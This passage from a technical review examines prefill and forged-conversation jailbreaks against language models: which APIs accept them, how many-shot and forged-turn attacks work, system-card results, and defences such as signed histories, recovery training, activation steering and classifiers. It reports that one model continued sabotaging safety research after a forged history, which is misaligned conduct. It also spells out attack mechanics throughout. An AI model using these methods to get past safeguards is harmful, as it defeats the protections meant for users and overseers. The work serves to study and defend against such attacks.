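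The GPT-4o results may not involve true prefilling. In Do's example, the attacker's text starts a JSON object, and GPT-4o's reply starts another with a different field name. A model continuing the attacker's text would be unlikely to start a second object. Azure may have accepted the final assistant message, treated it as a finished turn and let the model begin a new one. This would fit OpenAI's statement that it doesn't offer prefill, and might help explain why the rates for both GPT models were so low.

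### Who accepts prefills in late 2026

The evidence for the table below comes from different months of 2026, and providers can change their rules with little notice. "Accepts" means a caller can send the prefill, not that an attack will work.

| Provider or server | Accepts a prefill? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | No | Anthropic's documentation and Agno's notes |
| Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and older models still served | Yes | Anthropic's documentation |
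| OpenAI | No | Forum statement and Do |
| Google, Gemini | Yes, for 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash Preview | Tests by Do and by Brůna and colleagues |
| Google Cloud, Claude | Depends on the model | Do: Sonnet 4 yes, Opus 4.6 no |
| Amazon Bedrock | No for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B; depends on the model for Claude | Do, and developers' experience |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o | Accepts the request, but may not continue the text | Do |
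| DeepSeek | Yes, for V4 Flash | Test by Brůna and colleagues |
| Mistral, Moonshot AI | Unconfirmed | None from 2026 |
| Self-hosted servers | Yes, unless the operator blocks it | Do |

The same model can behave differently depending on which service the caller uses to reach it. Developers have used prefill with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock and got an error only when they moved to Sonnet 4.6, so Do's listing of Bedrock as blocking prefill altogether is too simple. A company that switches cloud providers, or adds a service that routes requests to several of them, could therefore make prefill available again without noticing. Do sensibly recommends testing for prefill even when the current API blocks it.

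Anthropic is gradually retiring the older Claude models from its own API. It retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. That leaves Haiku 4.5 and apparently Opus 4.5. However, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud still offer Sonnet 4, on which 8.3% of Do's attempts succeeded, and both kept Haiku 3.5 after Anthropic withdrew it in February. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller concern because it almost never complied in the tests by Brůna and colleagues.

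According to Do, three popular programs for self-hosting open-weight models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) accept a final assistant message by default. However, a server that accepts this message doesn't always continue it. In a discussion of prefill for llama.cpp, another such program, matteoserva notes that vLLM has a separate setting for callers who want the model to continue the final message, and suggests adding a start-up option to llama.cpp that would turn prefill off.

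An option to turn off prefill helps a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, because only the company controls the server. The option doesn't stop people who run the model themselves, because they can leave prefill on. DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot have all released open-weight models, so blocking prefill in their own APIs would not be enough to prevent people from prefilling those models.

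## What can a caller still do by forging earlier turns?

A caller who can't write the start of the model's reply can still forge earlier replies and let the model answer the next message. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, Claude models still behaved harmfully after forged replies, and newer models were not always more resistant than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely recognised a forged reply as foreign when asked, but it abandoned the forged reply's position about a third of the time.

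### How a forged turn differs from a prefill

An API that stores nothing between requests has no record of the model's earlier replies, so it has to accept the history that the caller sends. Developers have good reasons to change that history, such as adding sample replies to show the model what they want, shortening long conversations, restoring saved chats, or moving a conversation from one model to another. The API cannot distinguish a sample reply that demonstrates a format from a forged reply in which the model agrees to help with a weapon.

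When a caller forges earlier turns, the model still writes its whole reply, including the opening words, where refusal training has its strongest effect. A reasoning model also still reasons before it answers. The forged turns therefore have to make a refusal less likely, whereas a partial-turn prefill skips the point where the refusal would normally come.

In the earlier example, a model agrees to a harmful request 2% of the time and gives the harmful answer in 80% of those cases. A prefill that supplies the agreement raises compliance from 1.6% to 80%. If a forged history raised the chance of agreement to 30% and changed nothing else, compliance would be 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%.

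A forged history has one advantage over a prefill, which is that it can run to hundreds of exchanges, while a prefill is usually a few words or sentences. Where an API allows both, a caller can combine them. Do used both in the persona attacks that produced most of the successes in Trend Micro's test.

### One invented reply or hundreds

Two studies show how little a forged conversation needs to contain, and what happens when it gets very long.

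Russinovich and Salem (2025), of Microsoft, studied the short version in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*. In their Context Compliance Attack, the caller invents an earlier assistant reply that discusses a sensitive subject and offers more detail, then accepts the offer in the latest user message. The attack needs no search or second model, and it worked on most of the open and closed models they tested. They note that chat products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are not exposed to it because those products keep the conversation on their own servers.

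In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges did not work, but 256 worked consistently.

The effect grew predictably. If n is the number of invented exchanges, the model's average negative log-probability for a harmful answer roughly followed a power law:

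−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α)

If C is 8 and α is 0.5, the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03% after one exchange, 14% after 16, and 61% after 256. Learning harmless tasks from examples in a prompt followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack uses the same ability. If so, it would be hard to prevent the attack without damaging that ability, which developers want.

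Further safety training raised C but did not reduce α. In the example, if C doubles to 16, the attacker needs 1,024 exchanges to reach 61%, four times as many as before. So the training increased the number of exchanges an attack needs, but a long enough attack still works, and models now accept much longer prompts than in 2024.

Anil and colleagues put the whole invented dialogue inside a single user message, so their attack doesn't depend on the API accepting forged assistant turns.

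### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic tracks the problem with a measure called full-turn prefill susceptibility. An investigator model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and can insert harmful replies as if that model had written them. A judge model then scores how concerning the tested model's later behaviour was, from 1 to 10 in recent system cards. When Opus 4.6 launched without partial-turn prefill in February 2026, Anthropic told the investigator to forge complete turns more often than in earlier audits. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable, though less so than other models.

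Later cards do not show steady improvement:

| Model tested | Susceptibility to forged turns |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower than Opus 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 | About the same as Sonnet 4.6, higher than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | Slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly higher than Opus 5, lower than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

Mythos 5 shows the clearest decline in resistance to prefill attacks. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to them than other recent Claude models, though overall it cooperated with misuse about as often as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did. Similarly, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 harder to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 in general but slightly more susceptible to prefills. Better behaviour elsewhere evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to forged histories.

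Readers can't combine these comparisons into one ranking. Anthropic changes the investigator, the judge and the scenarios between cards, and the number of scenarios grew from about 770 for Opus 4.6 to about 2,100 for Mythos 5.1. The scores are also averages that mix frequency with severity. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps spoil a friend's birthday party.

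The September 2026 result may also overstate what customers can do. According to Anthropic, in some investigations of Mythos 5.1 the investigator wrote part of the model's thinking as well as its visible replies, and commercial users cannot do that.

Most people can't use Mythos 5 either. They get Fable 5, which has the same weights and additional classifiers for high-risk subjects. When a classifier is triggered, the API blocks the request, or passes it to an older Opus model if the developer has chosen that option. In a smaller audit with these safeguards, Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8, and more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus. That result covers every kind of misuse, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced the added weakness to forged replies.

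Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A forged history that triggers a classifier may therefore be passed to a model that is easier to persuade, although Anthropic notes that this model may also be less capable of giving dangerous help.

The text of the cards gives no success rate for forged turns, but the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a related test. The institute gave each model the record of an AI agent that had already begun to undermine a piece of AI safety research, presented as the model's own work. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without such a record, Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research.

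The institute was testing whether a model would continue misbehaving by itself, so 14% is not a jailbreak rate. It also cautions that models may never encounter such a history in real use. Still, the forged history clearly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and far more than it changed that of the three other models. One of the institute's concerns is that a misaligned copy of a model could spread its behaviour by passing on a history like this.

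### Three ways to insert text

A model that can recognise a forged turn might disregard it. Wang and colleagues tested this with harmless preferences. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice after nearly half of the insertions into its reasoning.

They wrote 1,527 questions with two options each, used seven wordings of every question to check that a model's choice was stable, and inserted text in one of three places:

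- **Thinking:** reasoning towards the other option, cut off in the middle of a sentence. Claude doesn't accept text in its real reasoning, so for Claude the researchers opened an imitation thinking block in the visible reply.
- **Direct answer:** the first 25 or so words of the reply, also cut off in the middle of a sentence.
- **Past round:** a complete earlier reply that chose the other option, followed by a user message asking for one final answer.

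Only the past-round method forges a turn in the sense used here. It also makes it easiest for the model to depart from the forged answer, because the user asks again and the model starts a new reply.

The researchers counted a model as resisting if its final answer moved away from the inserted position, and as detecting the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it replied that some of its earlier text was not its own. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate ranged from 9% to 35% across the three places, with no false alarms.

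The study often reports balanced accuracy, which can make detection sound better than it was. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of genuine texts that it accepts. The model flagged 35% of the thinking insertions and accepted 100% of the genuine texts, so its balanced accuracy was about 68%. A model that never flagged anything would score 50%.

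### Why noticing and resisting come apart

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

These figures imply that the 9% detection rate is for forged earlier replies, since the model flagged at least 28% of the direct-answer insertions and 35% of those in its thinking. If so, it both flagged and resisted about 5% of forged replies, and resisted about 33% in total. In the other two-thirds of cases, it kept to a choice it would not normally have made.

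Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across all models and methods (correlation 0.08), and they seem to depend on different cues. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Imitating a model's usual style made detection less likely.

Resistance, meaning a move away from the inserted position, depended mainly on whether that position disagreed with the model's usual choice. Disagreement multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model. At 6.5, a 10% chance of resistance would become about 42%.

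So a model can return to its usual answer just because it strongly tends to give that answer, whoever wrote the earlier turns. The same may be true of refusals. A model that strongly tends to refuse could do so after a forged agreement without detecting the forgery, and a model that detects it could still comply. But this is an inference from questions on topics like video games, and the study gives no rate for harmful requests.

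Detection also depends heavily on how someone asks. The 9% to 35% range comes from a yes-or-no question that the model had to answer without reasoning. Under the most favourable questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the thinking insertions. Warning models that someone might have edited their text increased detection and resistance, but it also led them to disown more genuine text.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues took ordinary conversations, replaced an assistant turn with text from another source, and asked 14 models about it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But an attacker is unlikely to ask, and when the researchers merely asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

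In one example, which the researchers label as cherry-picked, the forged assistant replies contained boasts about identity theft and other fraud. Opus 4.5 refused to continue and added that the earlier replies were not things it would say. The content gave this forgery away, and a more careful forger would presumably choose something less out of character.

### When a model disowns too much

A high rate of disowning text is little evidence that a model can tell its own text from someone else's unless it also recognises text it did write. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of records in which an AI agent had seriously misbehaved, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine records of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this way for comparison, so the model could have been disowning anything that looked bad.

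Claude Opus 4.6 shows that this is a real possibility. Given records of coding tasks, it denied producing nearly all of them, including most of those in which it had completed the task successfully. By contrast, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a record as their own when the task had succeeded. In some records, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the assistant's messages. Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a clue, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

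*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examined a similar question in ten open-weight models. The models claimed to have intended about 27% of the replies that prefills had forced. A model might deny intending a harmful reply just because it is harmful, without recognizing that someone else wrote part of it. The other 73% is therefore not a detection rate and doesn't show that these models did better than Opus 4.5.

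If a model accepts as genuine a quarter of the replies that someone forced on it, asking it is a poor way for a provider to decide which conversation histories to trust. The provider's servers can identify forgeries more reliably because they generated the genuine replies.

### Keeping the history on the server

Russinovich and Salem suggest two remedies. In the first, the provider stores the conversation and lets the caller add only new user messages, so the caller cannot submit an invented assistant reply.

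Storing conversations on the server prevents forged turns only if callers cannot supply their own history. OpenAI's Responses API, introduced in March 2025, can continue a stored conversation from an identifier, but it also accepts a history sent by the caller, so an attacker could still forge earlier turns.

If storage were compulsory, the provider would have to keep customers' conversations between requests, which conflicts with the policies of companies that want nothing retained. Developers could no longer carry a conversation from one provider to another or restore one from their own database. They would also need new functions for shortening a history or deleting a mistake, each designed so that callers can't use it to insert forged replies.

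### Signing the history

The second remedy leaves the conversation with the caller but makes changes detectable. With each reply, the API returns a short code that only the provider can compute, because the calculation uses a secret key k:

tag = MAC(k, all messages up to and including this reply)

When the caller sends the history back, the provider recomputes the message authentication code (MAC) for each reply and rejects any reply whose MAC doesn't match. The provider needs to store only the key.

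The tag has to cover the earlier messages as well as the reply. Otherwise a caller could get a genuine "Yes, I can help with that" to a harmless question and move it, with its valid tag, after a harmful one. But then a small edit near the start invalidates the tags on every later reply. Anthropic's check on the context before thinking blocks already has this effect on long-running agents, and signing every reply would extend it to conversations without such blocks.

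Signing would also rule out the sample replies that developers write by hand, unless the API made an exception for them. A provider that sells its models through several cloud services would need all of them to accept the same tags, or customers could not move a conversation from one service to another.

Neither remedy stops a caller from selecting among genuine replies. Suppose a model complies with each step of a five-step conversation 10% of the time. A caller who had to restart after every refusal would need about 100,000 conversations on average to get through all five steps, while one who can retry from the last success would need about 50 replies. Every reply in the resulting history would carry a valid tag. A provider could forbid such branching in stored conversations, but ordinary users rely on it whenever they regenerate an answer.

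A caller can also paste an invented dialogue into the user's own message, as Anil and colleagues did, and signatures don't cover what the user writes. Preventing callers from forging assistant turns should still help against short attacks like the one from Microsoft, which depend on the model treating one reply as its own, but it would probably help much less against hundreds of invented examples.

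As a compromise, an API could accept unsigned replies but pass them to the model as material from the user. Developers could then keep their samples and shortened histories, though the model would follow them less closely. To measure the benefit, a provider could send the same invented dialogue as assistant turns and as text in a user message, and compare how often the model complies.

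## What protects a model when a prefix does reach it?

Rejecting a prefill at the API protects only the models behind that API. Developers can also train a model to stop and refuse after a harmful opening, correct its internal state while it replies, or check the text with a separate classifier. In tests with fixed prefixes, the best training and correction methods usually cut attack success from more than half of requests to a few per cent. But those tests used small open-weight models, and nobody tried to defeat the defences. People have tried much harder to defeat separate classifiers, and have sometimes succeeded.

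### Training the model to turn back

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the start of a reply, so it rarely teaches a model to stop once a harmful answer is under way. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that do. Each one combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal, even in the middle of a sentence. Training minimises this loss:

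loss = α × average of [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

The second average covers harmless requests x′. Its targets y′ are the answers the model gave before the new training, and training on them discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 1% after a harmful opening, that example contributes 4.6 to the first average, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

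The researchers retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat using 256 harmful requests, with α set to 0.2. For half of the harmful examples k was 0, which makes them ordinary refusals, and for the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. After retraining, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded on 2.8% of requests, down from 42.1%, and prefilling 40 tokens succeeded on 4.5%, down from 57.0%.

The retrained model also resisted attacks that don't prefill the reply, though less well. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient-based suffix search, succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. Varying the sampling settings until the model complied succeeded on 11.3% of HEx-PHI requests, down from 54.9%.

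This protection seems to make the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions, though, so it is a poor test of how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

All the test prefixes were openings of harmful answers, like those in training, and none was longer than 40 tokens. The results therefore don't show how the model would handle a different kind of prefix, such as the imitation system notices that worked best for Struppek and colleagues.

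In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training carries over to new openings. Their method mainly defends open-weight models against people who edit the weights to remove refusals, but part of it teaches the model to refuse after an agreeing opening. They drew the training openings at random from a set of 86 and used different ones in the tests. A classifier scored how harmful the replies were, from 0 to 1. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average score under prefilling fell from 0.339 to 0.036. These averages aren't attack success rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

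Most of the remaining harm came from Mistral-7B, whose score fell from 0.773 to 0.231. The other seven models all ended at 0.022 or below. The researchers don't explain the difference.

Training on harmful openings accounted for only part of the improvement. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.101 with no defence, 0.062 with the method without these openings, and 0.022 with the full method. When Brugere and colleagues added the same openings to another defence, ReFAT, its score fell from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still worse than the undefended model. A third method, ART, also trains on harmful openings and scored 0.302. Other parts of a model's training can evidently outweigh the benefit of training on harmful openings.

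A low score can also mean that the training has damaged the model. Latent adversarial training, another defence in the comparison, averaged 0.003 under prefilling, better than INSEP. But it raised refusals of harmless requests on Llama-3.2-1B from 6% to 87%. INSEP raised them on all eight models, from 5% to 6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 10% to 22% on Phi-4, the largest increase. These figures are for the whole INSEP method, including the part that protects against weight editing.

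### Restoring refusal during the reply

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's internal state while the model processes the prefix and writes its reply. The method uses the fact that a prefix cannot alter anything the model computed before the prefix began.

The researchers tracked a refusal signal and a harmfulness signal through each prefix. Both weakened as the prefix got longer. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to its usual level for harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level. This fits Kwon's finding that small models comply with requests they internally represent as harmful.

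To measure the signals, the researchers listed words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words associated with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They then found the corresponding directions in the model's internal state using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how changes to that state affect the words the model goes on to produce. A score of 0 on a direction is the average for harmless text, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

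The defence then works in four steps:

1. **Read the anchor.** Just before the prefix, at the token that names the assistant's role, record the refusal and harmfulness scores.
2. **Decide whether to act.** If both scores are low, leave the model alone for this request.
3. **Set a target.** Multiply the larger of the two scores by a constant ρ, which is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
4. **Correct the state.** At each token of the prefix, raise the refusal score to the target if it is lower. Once the model is writing its own words, do this only when the refusal score drops below its value in step 1.

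Suppose the refusal score is 1.5 and the harmfulness score is 2 before the prefix, and ρ is 3. The target is then 3 × 2 = 6. If the refusal score drops to 0.5 partway through the prefix, the defence adds 5.5 to reach the target. The actual method does this in many layers and along several refusal directions at once.

Yang and colleagues tested a short agreeing sentence, the same for every request, and a long prefix, the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to the particular request. The table shows the attack success rates on StrongREJECT. Its last column shows how often each model refused harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous.

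| Model | Short prefix: no defence | Short prefix: J-Anchor | Long prefix: no defence | Long prefix: J-Anchor | Harmless requests refused, without and with J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 7.6%, 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 12.0%, 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 6.0%, 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% | 4.0%, 5.6% |

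J-Anchor worked about as well against long prefixes as short ones, except on Qwen3-8B. With J-Anchor, attacks on AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, succeeded at most 5.0% of the time for any model and either prefix length. Accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points on either of two sets of 100 math problems.

To check that J-Anchor worked by restoring refusal, the researchers applied the same correction along random directions. On three of the models, the short prefix still succeeded 35% to 50% of the time, so the direction mattered. On Gemma, however, random corrections cut the rate to 0.3%, almost as low as with J-Anchor. The low rate on Gemma may therefore come from disrupting the continuation, as in Kwon's experiment, where even an internal state taken from harmless requests brought refusals back.

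The measured refusal rate on harmless requests depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-Flash as a second judge, J-Anchor raised Gemma's refusal rate from 9.2% to 15.6% on XSTest and from 3.0% to 11.7% on OKTest, a similar collection. The other three models' rates changed by less than three percentage points on both.

The choice of judge also affects the comparison with a rival defence, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). It periodically inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant turn into a reply in progress, and checks the model's internal state there for signs of harm. Those signs are much clearer at the inserted tokens than in the ordinary text, and they get clearer as a harmful reply grows longer. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one version kept the long prefix's success rate at 2.5% or less on Qwen3-8B, the model where J-Anchor did worst. By the first judge's count, it refused far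 more harmless XSTest requests than J-Anchor on three of the four models, but by the second judge's count it refused slightly fewer on all four. It lowered mathematics scores more than J-Anchor did on some models.

The researchers sent every harmless request without a prefill, so there are no measurements of whether J-Anchor interferes when developers prefill an opening bracket or a character's name. It probably seldom would, since step 2 depends only on the request.

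### Checking the text with a separate classifier

The model's own refusal depends on which words are likely to come next, and a prefix changes that. A separate classifier judges a finished reply as a piece of text, and gives the same text the same verdict whether the model or the caller wrote its opening. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the caller is therefore

P(harmful answer gets through) = P(model writes it) × P(classifier misses it)

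In the earlier example, a prefill raised the chance that the model writes a harmful answer from 1.6% to 80%. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, the chance that one gets through rises from 0.08% to 4%. The prefix makes the attack 50 times as likely to work, but even a perfect prefix can't raise the success rate above 5%.

This holds only if the classifier reads the prefix together with the continuation. If it reads only the continuation, its input might be a list of quantities without the sentence that says what they are for. The attacker must also be unable to change the classifier's miss rate. For instance, a prefix that leads the model to answer in a cipher could make the answer harder to recognise. In tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, rewriting the request repeatedly usually got a reply past a classifier that screened replies.

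A prefix also cannot affect a classifier that reads only the request, but an attacker may get past the classifier by disguising the request.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply as the model writes it. The second can stop the reply partway. Language models write large numbers of training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed on dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. The company can therefore change the rules and train new classifiers without collecting real attacks.

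People spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break an early version with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most of a set of forbidden questions. None found one that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. An automated grader measured detail by checking whether each reply covered enough of the topics in that question's rubric.

A later version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These figures are not for the version that withstood the 3,000 hours. When Anthropic opened the later version to a public challenge in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak.

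*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its main classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look harmless by itself and still answer a harmful question. A first check, which uses little compute, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. If the first check used 1% as much compute as the second and passed on 2% of the traffic, the two together would use about 3% of the compute needed to run the second check on everything.

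The system also uses probes that read the model's internal state, which add little computation because the model has already produced that state. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses 40 times less computation than running their main classifier alone and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. HackerOne, which organises such testing, supported the work. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI attacked various versions.

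These results cover jailbreaks of every kind, so they don't show how much a prefill would add to the risk. The rules also cover a limited range of subjects, and outside that range only the model's own refusal protects against a prefix.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand. Some of the results were:

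| Defence | What it does | Tested against | Success rate of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful examples | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
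| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |

MetaSecAlign allowed only 2% of the attacks in a fixed test. More than 500 people competed to break some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

None of the defences described above was among the 12, so the study doesn't show that they fail. Of the 12, Circuit Breakers is the most similar to them, because its developers had also tested it against prefilling. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, it cut Mistral-7B's harm score under prefilling from 0.773 to 0.010 but left more than a third of that model's replies incoherent, and it hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's score. Circuit Breakers failed completely against an adapted attack, which shows how little a good result on fixed attacks proves. This concern applies most directly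 to recovery training. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks has rarely protected image classifiers or language models from new ones. Training has protected image classifiers when it kept searching for new attacks that worked on the partly trained model and used those. For recovery training, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers written in advance and Brugere and colleagues drew from a fixed list of openings, so neither group searched for openings that their model still followed.

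Qi and colleagues fitted the attack suffixes to their retrained model by running the suffix search directly on it. This general-purpose attack took no account of how the defence works, but it still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. They acknowledge that future attacks adapted to their defence may succeed.

J-Anchor has had no such test either. Yang and colleagues chose their prefixes without regard to the defence and always sent the harmful request in its original wording. This favours J-Anchor, which activates only if the model registers the request as harmful before the prefix begins. In the 2024 tests on Claude, a rewritten request combined with a prefix usually worked much better than a prefix alone. Testing J-Anchor against that combination would be far more informative than testing it against another set of prefixes.

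The evidence on training and correction also comes from small models. Qi and colleagues retrained a model with 7 billion parameters, and the largest models used for J-Anchor and INSEP had 8 billion and 14 billion. Large models sometimes abandon an inserted opening without any added defence, so the benefit of adding one could be smaller or larger for them.

Anthropic's classifiers have had the most relevant testing, since people spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them on a large production model. The failures in the table only partly show how such classifiers might fail. Three of the four commercial or research filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked were small models, and they screened for hidden instructions, which can read like routine office messages. By contrast, instructions for a weapon have to appear in the reply in a usable form, which gives a classifier more to detect.

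The automated attack on those filters also received each filter's confidence score. A provider can make a step-by-step search harder by withholding that score, just as it can withhold logprobs. But this defense is unreliable, because the human attackers succeeded even where they got little feedback.

Classifiers and run-time corrections protect a model only when users can't run it themselves, because those who can are able to leave these defenses out. Recovery training stays in the weights, but Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples could still undo their model's refusals.
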